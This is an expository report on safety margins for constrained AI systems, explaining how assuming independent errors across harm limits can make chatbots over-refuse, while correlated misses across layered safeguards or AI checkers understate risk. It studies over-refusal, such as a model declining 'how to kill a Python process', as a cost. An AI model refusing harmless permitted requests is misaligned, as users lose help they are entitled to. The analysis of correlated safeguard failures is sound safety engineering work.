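# When treating correlated uncertainties as independent makes safety-constrained AI too cautious

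## Safety limits, margins and errors that move together

Many AI systems pursue a goal under safety limits, which engineers call constraints. Each constraint requires some harm or other unwanted effect to stay below a stated level. For example, a delivery drone should reach its landing pad quickly but must not hit anything, and a chatbot should help its user but must not explain how to hurt someone. No one knows the true harm of an action in advance, so the system relies on an estimate, and its designers leave a margin between the estimate and the limit to allow for error. A system with several limits needs several margins, and designers commonly set each one as though the errors in the different estimates were independent. These errors often share a cause, and ignoring this may make a system more cautious than its stated safety target requires.

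### A goal and several limits

The usual mathematical form comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the system picks its actions. It earns an expected total reward J(π) and runs up expected total costs J₁(π), …, Jₘ(π), one for each kind of harm. The designer then wants to

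maximise J(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every i from 1 to m,

where bᵢ is the limit on cost i. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, review the algorithms for solving it. Why not simply subtract points for harm? The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the case of an agent that loses 100 points for a collision. If the agent expects to gain more than that elsewhere by colliding, it may well collide. A separate limit takes that trade off the table.

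We use two examples throughout. In the first, a language model earns reward for helpfulness and faces two limits, one on advice about violence and one on advice about crime. A chatbot that refuses every request meets both limits but helps nobody, so the reward has to encourage it to answer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot in roughly this way, with one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. In the second example, a drone flies between two trees to its landing pad, with a limit on the risk of hitting each tree.

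The formula above limits averages, and an average can hide a disaster: a drone that flies 99 harmless missions and wrecks itself on the hundredth may still have an acceptable mean cost. Safety engineers therefore often limit a probability instead. A joint chance constraint is a requirement that all limits hold together with at least a stated probability:

P(c₁ ≤ b₁ and … and cₘ ≤ bₘ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where cᵢ is the cost that actually occurs and ε is the allowed probability of failure. An individual chance constraint covers one limit only. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review written for operators of power grids, note that individual constraints are much the easier of the two to compute with. This is a large part of why designers split a joint requirement into separate ones.

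### Randomness in the world and error in the estimate

The drone's motion shows both reasons an estimate can be wrong. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the next state as f(x, a) + w, where x is the current state, a is the action, f is the true law of motion and w is random noise, such as a gust of wind. The drone also has to learn f from data, and its estimate of f is somewhat off.

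Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory (randomness in the world) and the second epistemic (lack of knowledge). *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the wind load on a building. Longer weather records improve an engineer's statistics of the wind but don't reduce how much the wind varies.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data can remove, is too simple. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region and the question concerns another. No amount of further data from the first region helps, but a single observation from the second answers the question. Similarly, a harm classifier could train on another million everyday messages and still not learn programmers'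 slang if none of them contains any.

For language models, epistemic uncertainty is large and varies from one harm to the next. OpenAI offers developers a classifier that scores text for thirteen categories of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the classifier's accuracy as the area under the precision–recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the classifier finds most of the harmful texts with few false alarms. The area is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, 0.747 for advice on illegal acts and only 0.637 for threatening harassment. A designer who gave all thirteen scores the same margin would be ignoring these large differences in accuracy.

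### The margin rule

Take one uncertain cost by itself. Its marginal distribution is the probability distribution of that quantity taken alone, whatever the others are doing. Write μ for its mean, which is the system's best estimate, and σ for its standard deviation, the typical size of the error. The common rule for a margin is then

μ + kσ ≤ b.

The estimated cost μ plus k standard deviations σ must not exceed the limit b. The value of k depends on ε, the highest failure probability the designer will accept. If the cost has a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that it exceeds b is 1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This chance is at most ε exactly when (b − μ)/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(1 − ε), so k = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

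| Allowed failure probability | k |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 |
| 5% | 1.64 |
| 4% | 1.75 |
| 2% | 2.05 |
| 1% | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 |

Suppose the chatbot rates a draft reply for violence on a scale from 0 to 1, with a limit of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At an allowed failure probability of 2%, the margin is 0.205, so the chatbot can send the reply only if the estimated harm is 0.295 or less. It would withhold a reply with an estimate of 0.32, even though that estimate is 1.8 standard deviations below the limit and, on the same normal assumption, the reply has about a 96% chance of being within the limit.

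Most refusals of that kind are over-refusals. An over-refusal is a language model's refusal of a request that it could have answered safely. *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of prompts for measuring over-refusal, uses practically the same definition. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Any margin will produce some over-refusals in exchange for protection against error. The margin is too large only if it gives more protection than the target requires.

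The value of k in this rule depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. Geng and Xie also list a rule for designers who know the mean and spread of the errors but not the shape of their distribution. In that rule k is √((1 − ε)/ε), which at 2% is 7, compared with 2.05 for the bell curve. Excess caution can therefore come from doubt about the shape of a single distribution, regardless of how several errors relate.

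### One misread prompt, two wrong scores

Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Otherwise they are dependent. Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other, so it can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, a drone's sideways drift, equally likely to be left or right, has zero correlation with its distance from the planned path, even though the drift completely determines that distance. Statisticians use a function called a copula to describe the whole relation.

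Assuming independence changes the estimated probability of failure even when there is only one limit. Li and colleagues give the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 and whose load averages 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. The gap between strength and load averages 30. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8, and the probability of collapse is 0.27%. With a correlation of 0.5 between strength and load, the probability falls to about 0.03%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it rises to about 0.8%.

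The errors in two harm estimates can be related because both can come from the same misreading of a prompt. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How can I kill a Python process?", which is a question about stopping a computer program. If the system takes "kill" literally, its violence score will be too high, and so will its crime score, since killing is also a crime. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports a real case of this misreading, in which a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 2 declined to answer the same question, saying it could not help with "illegal or harmful activities".

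Suppose the error in each score is the sum of a shared part, which comes from reading the prompt, and a private part, which affects only that score, with all the parts independent of one another. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.08 and each private part 0.06, the error in each score has a standard deviation of √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10, as in the example above. The correlation between the two errors is the shared part's fraction of the variance, 0.0064/0.0100, or 0.64. Someone who examined only one of the scores could find the standard deviation of 0.10 but not the correlation.

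In practice, scores come from a common reading of the input. According to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, one request to one model returns all thirteen category scores for the same input. Similarly, the drone computes its distance to both trees from one estimate of its position. There the shared error has the opposite effect, because a drone that is further left than estimated is closer to the left tree and further from the right one.

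In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) made the general point for structural engineers that lack of knowledge may introduce dependence among events that would otherwise be unrelated. For example, a wrong figure for the drone's weight shifts every predicted position in the same direction, even though two gusts a minute apart may be unrelated.

Even separately built language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used one method of reading true-or-false judgements from models' internal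 activity and found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. Neither study examined two harm scores from one model. Those scores share far more machinery than two separate models do, so it would be surprising if their errors were unrelated, but the strength of the correlation has to be measured.

### The claim that separate margins are too wide

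Suppose the chatbot's designer will accept a 4% chance that a reply breaks at least one of the two limits. Geng and Xie describe the usual practice as dividing this allowance equally, which gives each limit 2% and a k of 2.05. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, which is almost exactly the 4% allowed. But if the errors are identical and both scores are equally far from their limits, the reply breaks both limits or neither, so the overall risk is only 2%. Each limit could then have the full 4%, with a k of 1.75. With this smaller margin, the reply with an estimated harm of 0.32 on both scales would come to 0.495 and be sent, whereas the separate margins blocked it.

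This report examines the claim that setting margins separately leads to too much caution when errors move together. Geng and Xie make this point about chance constraints in general, saying that treating constraints separately can be quite conservative when they are correlated.

The effect depends on how much of the error is shared and on the number of limits. If the errors are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.64, the risk of at least one violation falls only from 3.96% to about 3.5%. The designer could lower k to roughly 1.99, but the system would still withhold the reply at 0.32. With thirteen limits, k could fall further, since splitting the 4% equally gives a k of 2.74, while fully shared errors would again need only 1.75.

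Over-refusal alone is poor evidence for the claim, because it has other causes. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts such as requests to "kill the lights", attributes over-refusal to models reacting to single words and missing the meaning of the sentence. *GLiGuard* (2026) finds that harmless uses of trigger words are still the main source of false alarms in a safety classifier. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models answered more harmless prompts after a change to their training answers, with no margin involved. When a model misreads a prompt, the estimate itself is wrong. Calculating margins better might let a few borderline replies through, but it would not correct the misreading.

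Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as failure. In the chatbot example, the system fails if any one limit fails. OpenAI's classifier likewise sets its overall flag if any category is flagged, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) rates a reply by the highest of its thirteen scores. Under such a rule, failure is less likely when errors coincide than when they are independent, so margins set separately for each limit come out too wide. The reverse is true when two AI checkers review the same statement and a falsehood gets through only if both accept it. Gorbett and colleagues give the figures for checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of falsehoods get past both. If the other checker also makes every mistake the better one makes, 5% do, and a designer who had assumed independence would have understated the risk tenfold.

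## Writing down the failure event to see which way the error runs

A designer can't tell whether separate margins are too wide without first writing down the failure event, meaning which combinations of failed limits or checks lead to harm. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) defines events by treating each requirement as a true-or-false statement and joining the statements with logical operators such as AND, OR and "at least k of". A joint chance constraint is the special case that uses only AND, which can be stricter than necessary. Power grid operators, for example, give some lines and generators priority over others and may not need every capacity limit to hold at once.

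The two kinds of event that matter most here are any-of and all-of failures. An any-of failure happens when at least one component or limit fails, as in what engineers call a series system. An all-of failure happens only when every component fails, as in a parallel or redundant system. Two further cases arise when uncertain quantities combine into a total or a difference.

### Any one limit is enough

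Suppose a chatbot has five harm limits, and its margins leave each one a 2% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five limits hold with probability 0.98⁵, and so

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

If the failures always coincide, the probability of at least one failure is 2%. It can be at most 10%, the sum of the five separate probabilities, and it reaches 10% only if no two limits ever fail together. The rule that the probability never exceeds this sum is called the union bound, or Boole's or Bonferroni's inequality.

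Suppose the designer wants the total risk, not just each separate risk, to be 2%. If the designer treats the five failures as independent, each limit may fail with probability 1 − 0.98^(1/5), or about 0.4%, which requires a k of 2.65 instead of 2.05. With a limit of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, the highest estimate the chatbot can accept falls from 0.295 to 0.235. If the five failures actually coincide, a k of 2.05 is enough, and the chatbot unnecessarily withholds every reply with an estimate between those two values.

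Full coincidence is an extreme case, though. If the errors are jointly normal and each pair has the correlation of 0.64 from the earlier two-score example, the total risk at k = 2.05 is about 6.6%, and keeping it at 2% requires a k of about 2.55. The designer who assumed independence used 2.65. So with five limits, even at this fairly strong correlation, the designer is too cautious by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Accounting for the correlation would raise the highest acceptable estimate from 0.235 to 0.245.

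### Every safeguard has to miss

An explosion needs both a fuel leak and a spark. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, use this as their example of an event that requires two others. Layered safeguards on a chatbot have the same form. Say a harmful request has to get past a filter on the prompt, the model's own training to refuse, and a filter on the reply, and each of these misses 5% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent,

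P(all miss) = pⁿ = 0.05³ = 0.0125%,

or one request in 8,000. If all three miss the same requests, the true figure is 5%, or one in 20. The designer has then understated the risk by a factor of 400.

Partial dependence causes most of this error. If the safeguards' errors are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.64 between each pair, about 0.9% of harmful requests get past all three, roughly 70 times as many as if the errors were independent. The same correlation only cut the any-of risk from 9.6% to 6.6%.

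Voting falls between the two. Suppose three checkers review each request and the system blocks it if at least two object. A harmful request gets through when at least two checkers miss it. If each checker misses 5% of harmful requests, 0.725% get through when the misses are independent and 5% when the checkers make identical mistakes. The rate rises to 7.5% if misses always come in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs missing a different 2.5% of harmful requests while the third checker objects.

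### Why independence lies close to one end of the range

The difference between any-of and all-of failure comes down to how often failures overlap. Ferson and colleagues draw two failures as areas inside a square, where area stands for probability. Once the sizes a and b of the two areas are known, the only thing left to settle about their dependence is the size of the overlap, here written o. Then

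P(A or B) = a + b − o, and P(A and B) = o.

The overlap can be as large as the smaller of the two areas and, if a and b add up to no more than 1, as small as zero. Under independence it is a × b. For two failures of 2% each, the overlap can be anywhere from 0 to 2%, and independence puts it at 0.04%, one fiftieth of the way up that range. Assuming independence is therefore almost the same as assuming that rare failures never happen together. That is close to the worst case for an any-of event, because each failure then adds its full probability to the total, and close to the best case for an all-of event, which requires the failures to happen together.

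This depends on the failures being rare. Ferson and colleagues also work through two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. The chance of at least one can range from 0.29 to 0.51, and is 0.45 under independence. The chance of both can range from 0 to 0.22, and is 0.06 under independence. Both independent figures are well inside their ranges, and the chance of at least one failure could be noticeably higher than a designer had calculated by assuming independence.

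*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) proves a limit on the correlation gap, which is the expected cost under the worst possible dependence divided by the expected cost under independence, with the separate probabilities held fixed. The gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, whenever the cost never falls as failures accumulate and each additional failure adds no more than it would have added earlier, a property called submodularity. An any-of failure meets both conditions because the first failure incurs the full cost and later ones add nothing.

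Their example of a gap that approaches 1.58 is an any-of event. If n items each fail with probability 1/n and the failures are mutually exclusive, one of them is certain to happen. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 63% as n grows.

No sensible safety case has separate risks that add up to 100%, and when their sum s is small, the gap is much smaller. Under independence, the probability that no limit fails is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), which is at most e^(−s), so the gap is at most s/(1 − e^(−s)), or roughly 1 + s/2. At s = 10%, a designer who assumed independence has understated the risk by no more than about 5% of its value. For the five limits above, the designer can have understated the risk by at most 0.4 of a percentage point, but may have overstated it almost fivefold, as 9.6% instead of 2%. For rare any-of failures,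 the error from assuming independence runs almost entirely towards caution.

The all-of case has no comparable protection. Harm occurs only when the last item fails, so each additional failure can add more harm than the ones before it. This is the opposite property, supermodularity. Agrawal and colleagues show that for such costs the gap can grow exponentially with the number of items. In their example, a supplier serves n customers, each of whom places an order with probability one half. Capacity is cheap in advance and costs 2ⁿ per unit afterwards. With ten customers, a supplier who assumes independence buys nine units, because all ten customers would order together only once in 1,024 times. The supplier expects to pay 10 in total. If the customers in fact all order or all stay away, the supplier is one unit short half the time and the expected total is 521. Buying all ten units in advance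 would have cost 12.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest using the gap to decide how much effort to put into learning about dependence. For an any-of system with rare failures, measuring the dependence can recover some lost usefulness but will seldom reveal a hidden danger. For a redundant system, measuring it may show that the safety case is wrong by orders of magnitude.

Checking failures two at a time is not enough, because three or more may still be related even when every pair is independent. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) compares the worst case under any dependence with the worst case under pairwise independence. For an any-of failure, earlier work had shown that the first is at most 4/3 of the second, so a successful pairwise check lowers the highest possible risk by at most a quarter. For the wider class of submodular costs,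 Ramachandra proves that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to the old limit of 1.58 as the number of items grows.

The three safeguards could pass every pairwise check for independence and still all miss together 0.25% of the time, if the third always misses whenever any two do. That is 20 times the 0.0125% that multiplying their individual miss rates gives. The chance that at least one safeguard misses is 14.5%, barely above the 14.3% under full independence.

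### Totals and differences

Some systems fail because a total is too large. Take a drone that flies out to its landing pad and back, and suppose the energy estimate for each leg has a standard deviation of 1 watt-hour. The variance of the total is

Var(X + Y) = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and a 2% risk of running out calls for a reserve of 2.05 × 1.41, or 2.90 watt-hours. But if the drone is heavier than its designers think, both legs use more energy than estimated. With a correlation of 0.8 the standard deviation is 1.90 and the drone needs a reserve of 3.90. With only 2.90 in hand, it runs out on about 6% of its flights, three times the target. Here positive correlation makes the independent calculation unsafe.

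A steady wind has the opposite effect, because a headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way back. At a correlation of −0.8, the standard deviation of the total is only 0.63, and a reserve of 1.30 would be enough.

The positive case gets worse with more legs. If n errors have the same standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For five legs, the standard deviation is 2.24σ under independence and 4.58σ at a correlation of 0.8. Negative correlation is more limited, because five errors can't all move in opposite directions to one another. For five legs, ρ can't go below −0.25, since the variance would then be negative.

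For a difference, the last term of the formula changes sign:

Var(X − Y) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Suppose a chatbot writes two drafts in reply to the same prompt and prefers one over the other only when it is 98% sure that one is safer. Each harm estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both depend on the same reading of the prompt. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 1.6), or 0.63. A designer who assumed independence would use 1.41 and require a gap of 2.90 between the drafts, when 1.30 is enough. A misreading of the prompt raises or lowers both estimates together, so it largely cancels when they are compared. The earlier building example also depends on a difference, strength minus load, which is why a positive correlation made collapse less likely there.

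Ovalle and colleagues give the variance of any weighted combination of jointly normal quantities as zᵀΣz, where z is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of all the variances and covariances. Weights of 1 and 1 give the total, and weights of 1 and −1 give the difference. A designer who has written the failure event as a weighted combination can tell the direction of the error from the signs of the weights. When the limit lies above the expected value, positive correlation between two quantities adds to the risk if their weights have the same sign and reduces it if the signs differ.

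### Errors that pull in opposite directions

Separate margins are too cautious when failures tend to happen together, but the drone between two trees can't hit both at once. If it has a 2% chance of hitting each tree, the total risk is exactly 4%, slightly more than the 3.96% it would be if the collisions were independent. The separate margins are therefore not too cautious here, and a designer who narrowed them because the errors are correlated would exceed the risk target.

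The understatement is tiny, as expected from the overlap argument. Ferson and colleagues calculate that if two failures have probabilities of 0.003 and 0.005 and can only be negatively dependent, the chance of at least one lies between 0.007985, the figure under independence, and 0.008.

Negative dependence makes redundant systems more reliable. Ferson and colleagues describe a pair of safety systems in which one always responds first to a particular kind of trigger. If use wears a system out, the one that responds first wears out while the other stays in good condition, so the two are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

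The first two rows of the table compare independent failures with failures that overlap as much as possible and as little as possible. The other two rows use correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 between quantities that each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Case | Independent | Errors move together | Errors oppose each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that any of five limits fails (2% each) | 9.6% | 2% | 10% |
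| Risk that all three safeguards miss (5% each) | 0.0125% | 5% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of a total | 1.41 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation of a difference | 1.41 | 0.63 | 1.90 |

Real systems often combine these cases, and then it matters which errors share a cause. For example, a system might guard against five kinds of harm with two checks each, where every check misses 5% of cases and the system fails if both checks miss for any one harm. If all the misses are independent, the risk of failure is 1 − (1 − 0.05²)⁵, or 1.2%. If the two checks on each harm always miss together but the five harms remain unrelated, the risk rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If all ten checks miss together, it falls to 5%. An average correlation over all ten checks would not show whether the correlation is within harms, which raises the risk, or between them, which lowers it.

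### Three calculations that people call independent

People describe at least three different calculations as treating uncertainties independently, and only one of them assumes statistical independence.

That one is multiplying probabilities, as in 0.98⁵ or 0.05³. Ferson and colleagues put the belief that all variables are independent first in their list of myths about dependence. They write that most risk analysts know better, but many assume independence anyway because it simplifies the arithmetic or because they have no data on the dependence. They point out that a lack of evidence about dependence is not evidence of independence. The assumption is sometimes absurd, as when an analyst treats a component's mass as independent of its surface area.

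Splitting a total risk budget among the limits is a different calculation because it relies on the union bound, which holds under every kind of dependence. Dividing 2% equally among five limits gives each 0.4% and a k of 2.652, while multiplication under independence gives a k of 2.649. Although the margins are practically the same, only the split budget guarantees that the total risk stays within 2% if the failures turn out to be mutually exclusive. With the multiplied budget, the total would slightly exceed 2%. A designer who splits the budget has therefore not assumed independence, even though the resulting margin looks as if it came from that assumption.

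Splitting the allowance can still be wasteful. Ovalle and colleagues call it quite conservative in practice, even when the designer chooses the best possible shares. Geng and Xie blame badly chosen shares as well as correlation, and add that some conservatism can remain even with independent constraints and ideal shares. That remainder hardly matters when failures are rare. For example, five independent limits at 0.4% each use 1.98% of the 2% allowance. Badly chosen shares can waste much more. If one of two limits is never in danger of being broken, an equal split wastes half the allowance. The designer can fix that by moving the unused share to the other limit, without knowing how the errors are related.

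The remaining practice is to give each uncertain quantity its own worst value, regardless of the others. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, call this "nondependence", meaning that any value in one quantity's range can occur with any value in another's. Researchers who calculate with ranges often call this independence, but Ferson and Kreinovich warn against that term because nondependence doesn't involve probability. Independent quantities can both take their worst values, but they seldom do. Under nondependence, the designer plans for that combination however unlikely it is.

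For a total, this gives the same answer as perfect dependence. If X lies between a₁ and a₂ and Y between b₁ and b₂, the largest possible total is a₂ + b₂. Two quantities that always rise and fall together across their ranges peak together, so their total reaches the same maximum. Ferson and Kreinovich list the same range for the sum in both cases. In their example, one quantity lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 11. The total runs from 1 to 12 under both nondependence and perfect dependence, but only from 2 to 11 if high values of one always go with low values of the other.

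In the drone example, the reserve is 4.11 watt-hours if each leg has to allow for its own error of 2.05, compared with 2.90 for independent errors and 3.90 for a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation really is 0.8, modelling it saves only 0.21 watt-hours, even though a designer who finds 4.11 too cautious may blame the failure to model it. The saving is much larger when the errors are close to independent.

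The waste grows with the number of quantities, n, because the sum of their worst values grows in proportion to n, while the typical error in their total grows only with √n if they are independent. Geng and Xie compare two sets of errors for a plan to withstand, where the errors are independent, average zero and lie between −1 and 1. A box contains every combination of errors, including all of them at their worst. A ball leaves out the corners of the box and, at an allowed risk of ε, needs a radius of only √(2 ln(1/ε)), or about 2.8 for 2%. For a total of 100 such errors, the box requires a reserve of 100 and the ball a reserve of 28. With fewer than eight errors, the ball requires the larger reserve, and designers can use the region common to both. The ball's guarantee depends on independence, so a shared cause could undermine it, whereas the box is safe under any dependence.

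When each limit involves only one uncertain quantity, the box adds no extra caution, because each limit gets its own margin as before. The extra caution appears when several quantities enter the same limit, and it is greatest for differences. The worst case for X − Y has X at its highest and Y at its lowest, as if the two were perfectly negatively correlated. For the two drafts, with each estimate allowed its own error of 2.05, the chatbot would require a gap of 4.11, more than three times the 1.30 it needs. Some reinforcement learning methods build the same kind of caution into training by using rectangular uncertainty sets, which let each uncertain part of a model take its worst value regardless of the others.

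## Bounding the risk when the dependence is unknown

Designers often know roughly how likely each limit is to fail but have no data on how often the failures coincide. They can still calculate the lowest and highest total risk consistent with what they know. The range is wide when they know only the separate probabilities and narrows once they also know how often each pair fails together.

### What separate probabilities guarantee

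Let p₁, …, pₙ be the separate failure probabilities. Fréchet's bounds hold under any dependence at all:

max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min pᵢ

The upper bound on the first line is the union bound. For three failures with a probability of 1% each, the risk that at least one occurs is between 1% and 3%, and the risk that all three occur is between 0 and 1%. The individual probabilities alone can't narrow these ranges, because some form of dependence produces each endpoint.

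The lower bound on the probability of all-of failure is usually zero. Baker and Toomey (2016), in *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, a study of power networks, point out that this bound rarely helps when failures are unlikely or numerous. The upper bound is safe but conservative. For the chatbot's three safeguards it is 5%, which one safeguard alone would guarantee, so the designer needs evidence about dependence before claiming that the other two reduce the risk further.

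### What positive dependence adds

Structural engineers have a slightly narrower range for any-of failure, which Cornell published in *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems* (1967). Zhao, Zhong and Ang (2007), in *Estimating Joint Failure Probability of Series Structural Systems*, write it as

max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The upper bound is now the value under independence, so a designer who assumed independence can't have understated the risk. For three failures with a 1% probability each, the bound is 2.97%, which is barely below 3%.

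The upper bound holds only if all the limits are met together at least as often as they would be if they were independent. This is true if the errors come from a set of independent causes and no cause raises one error while lowering another. A misread prompt that raises both of a chatbot's harm scores is an allowed cause, but the position error of a drone between two trees isn't, because it moves the drone closer to one tree and farther from the other.

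For jointly normal errors, the correlations determine whether Cornell's upper bound holds. Slepian's inequality applies to two sets of jointly normal variables with the same means and standard deviations. If every correlation in the first set is at least as high as the corresponding one in the second, the variables in the first set are at least as likely to all stay below the same limits. Comparing the actual errors with independent ones shows that Cornell's upper bound holds whenever no correlation is negative. If no correlation is positive, the independent figure is the lowest possible risk.

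Šidák's inequality covers limits on both sides of an expected value. For jointly normal errors X₁, …, Xₙ with mean zero,

P(|X₁| ≤ c₁ and … and |Xₙ| ≤ cₙ) ≥ P(|X₁| ≤ c₁) × … × P(|Xₙ| ≤ cₙ),

whatever the correlations, including negative ones. Suppose a drone must stay within a band of heights and a band of sideways positions, and has a 2% chance of leaving each. Its total risk is then at most 3.96%. The drone has to aim for the middle of each band, though, since the inequality requires limits at equal distances on either side.

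Neither inequality holds for every error distribution. In the earlier example, the three safeguards were independent in pairs and so had zero correlation, yet the chance of at least one miss was slightly higher than if all three had been independent.

Cornell thought that failures in many civil engineering structures were closer to perfectly dependent than to independent. If so, the largest single failure probability is a good estimate of the total risk. A designer of AI systems would need measurements before relying on this estimate, because it is too low whenever dependence is less than perfect. For redundant safeguards with positively correlated normal errors, assuming independence gives the lower bound on the risk.

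### Adding what is known about pairs

In 1979 the structural engineer Ove Ditlevsen published much narrower bounds, which also use pᵢⱼ, the probability that failures i and j happen together. Haukaas (2024), in *System Reliability*, writes them out term by term for up to four failures. In general form they are

p₁ + Σ max(0, pᵢ − Σ pᵢⱼ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + Σ (pᵢ − max pᵢⱼ),

where the outer sums run over i from 2 to n, and the inner sum and the last maximum run over every j below i.

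This method counts the failures one at a time, adding only the part of each that the earlier ones don't cover. If three failures each have a 1% chance of happening, and every pair has a 0.4% chance of happening together, the first adds its full 1%. The second adds 0.6%, because it overlaps the first by 0.4%. The third overlaps each of the others by 0.4%, so it adds 0.6% if those two overlaps are the same cases, but only 0.2% if they have no cases in common.

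| Failure | Least it can add | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1% |
| Second | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Third | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Total | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The risk is therefore between 1.8% and 2.2%, compared with 2.97% under independence. The exact value depends only on how often all three failures coincide. If the errors are jointly normal, an overlap of 0.4% implies a correlation of about 0.82 and a total risk of about 2.05%.

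A designer with a total allowance of 2.2% could give each of these limits a full 1%, with a k of 2.33. Under the union bound, each could have only 0.73%, with a k of 2.44. Even at this high correlation, then, knowing how often pairs of limits fail together reduces each margin by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction would be smaller, because two normally distributed quantities that each fail 1% of the time would fail together only about 0.13% of the time.

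The bounds can depend on the order in which the designer counts the failures. Suppose the second and third failures never occur together, but each has a 0.4% chance of occurring together with the first. The true risk is 2.2%. Counting the first failure first gives an upper bound of 2.2%, while counting it last gives 2.6%. Haukaas recommends checking every order. If the pair probabilities are exact, every order gives valid bounds, so the designer can keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

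Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a structure with four ways of failing and a correlation of 0.86 between each pair. Using their estimates of the probability that each pair of failures happens together, they bounded the risk between 0.98% and 1.02%, and numerical integration gave 0.99%. Cornell's bounds for the same structure are 0.62% and 1.39%. In another example, a simple frame, they calculated bounds of 0.070% and 0.093%, but 10 million simulated cases gave a risk of 0.061%, below both. The bounds were wrong because the probabilities for the separate failures were inaccurate. Correcting those changed the bounds to 0.058% and 0.071%. An AI designer whose harm classifier is poorly calibrated would face the same problem, and better information about dependence would not fix it.

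The bounds are narrowest when dependence has the least effect on the total risk. Ditlevsen (1982) reports in *System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning* that they are very narrow when most correlations are below about 0.5 and the total risk is low. For higher correlations, he proposes conditioning, which involves calculating the bounds for each possible value of a shared cause and then averaging the results.

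Other kinds of failure event need a more general method. Each of n limits can fail or hold, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, and a computer can vary the probabilities of these combinations to find the highest and lowest possible total risk. *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* shows that this works even when the engineer knows only some of the limits' individual failure probabilities, or only a range for them. Thirteen harm limits would give 8,192 combinations, which is manageable, but each additional limit doubles the number.

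### Dividing a risk budget

Most designers divide the total risk among the limits without calculating overlaps. Baker and Bernstein (2018), in *Joint Chance Constraints in AC Optimal Power Flow*, call this the most popular approach and say the shares are usually equal. It remains common. For example, *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) considers n reservoirs, each with a minimum and maximum permitted volume, and gives each of the 2n limits a share of ε/(2n).

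Dividing the risk budget raises k much more when the designer makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. *Continuous-Time Aggregation of Massive Flexible HVAC Loads Considering Uncertainty for Reserve Provision* (2026) divides its budget equally and then applies the earlier rule for errors of unknown shape to each share. Under that rule, dividing 2% among five limits raises k from 7 to 15.8, but only from 2.05 to 2.65 for normal errors.

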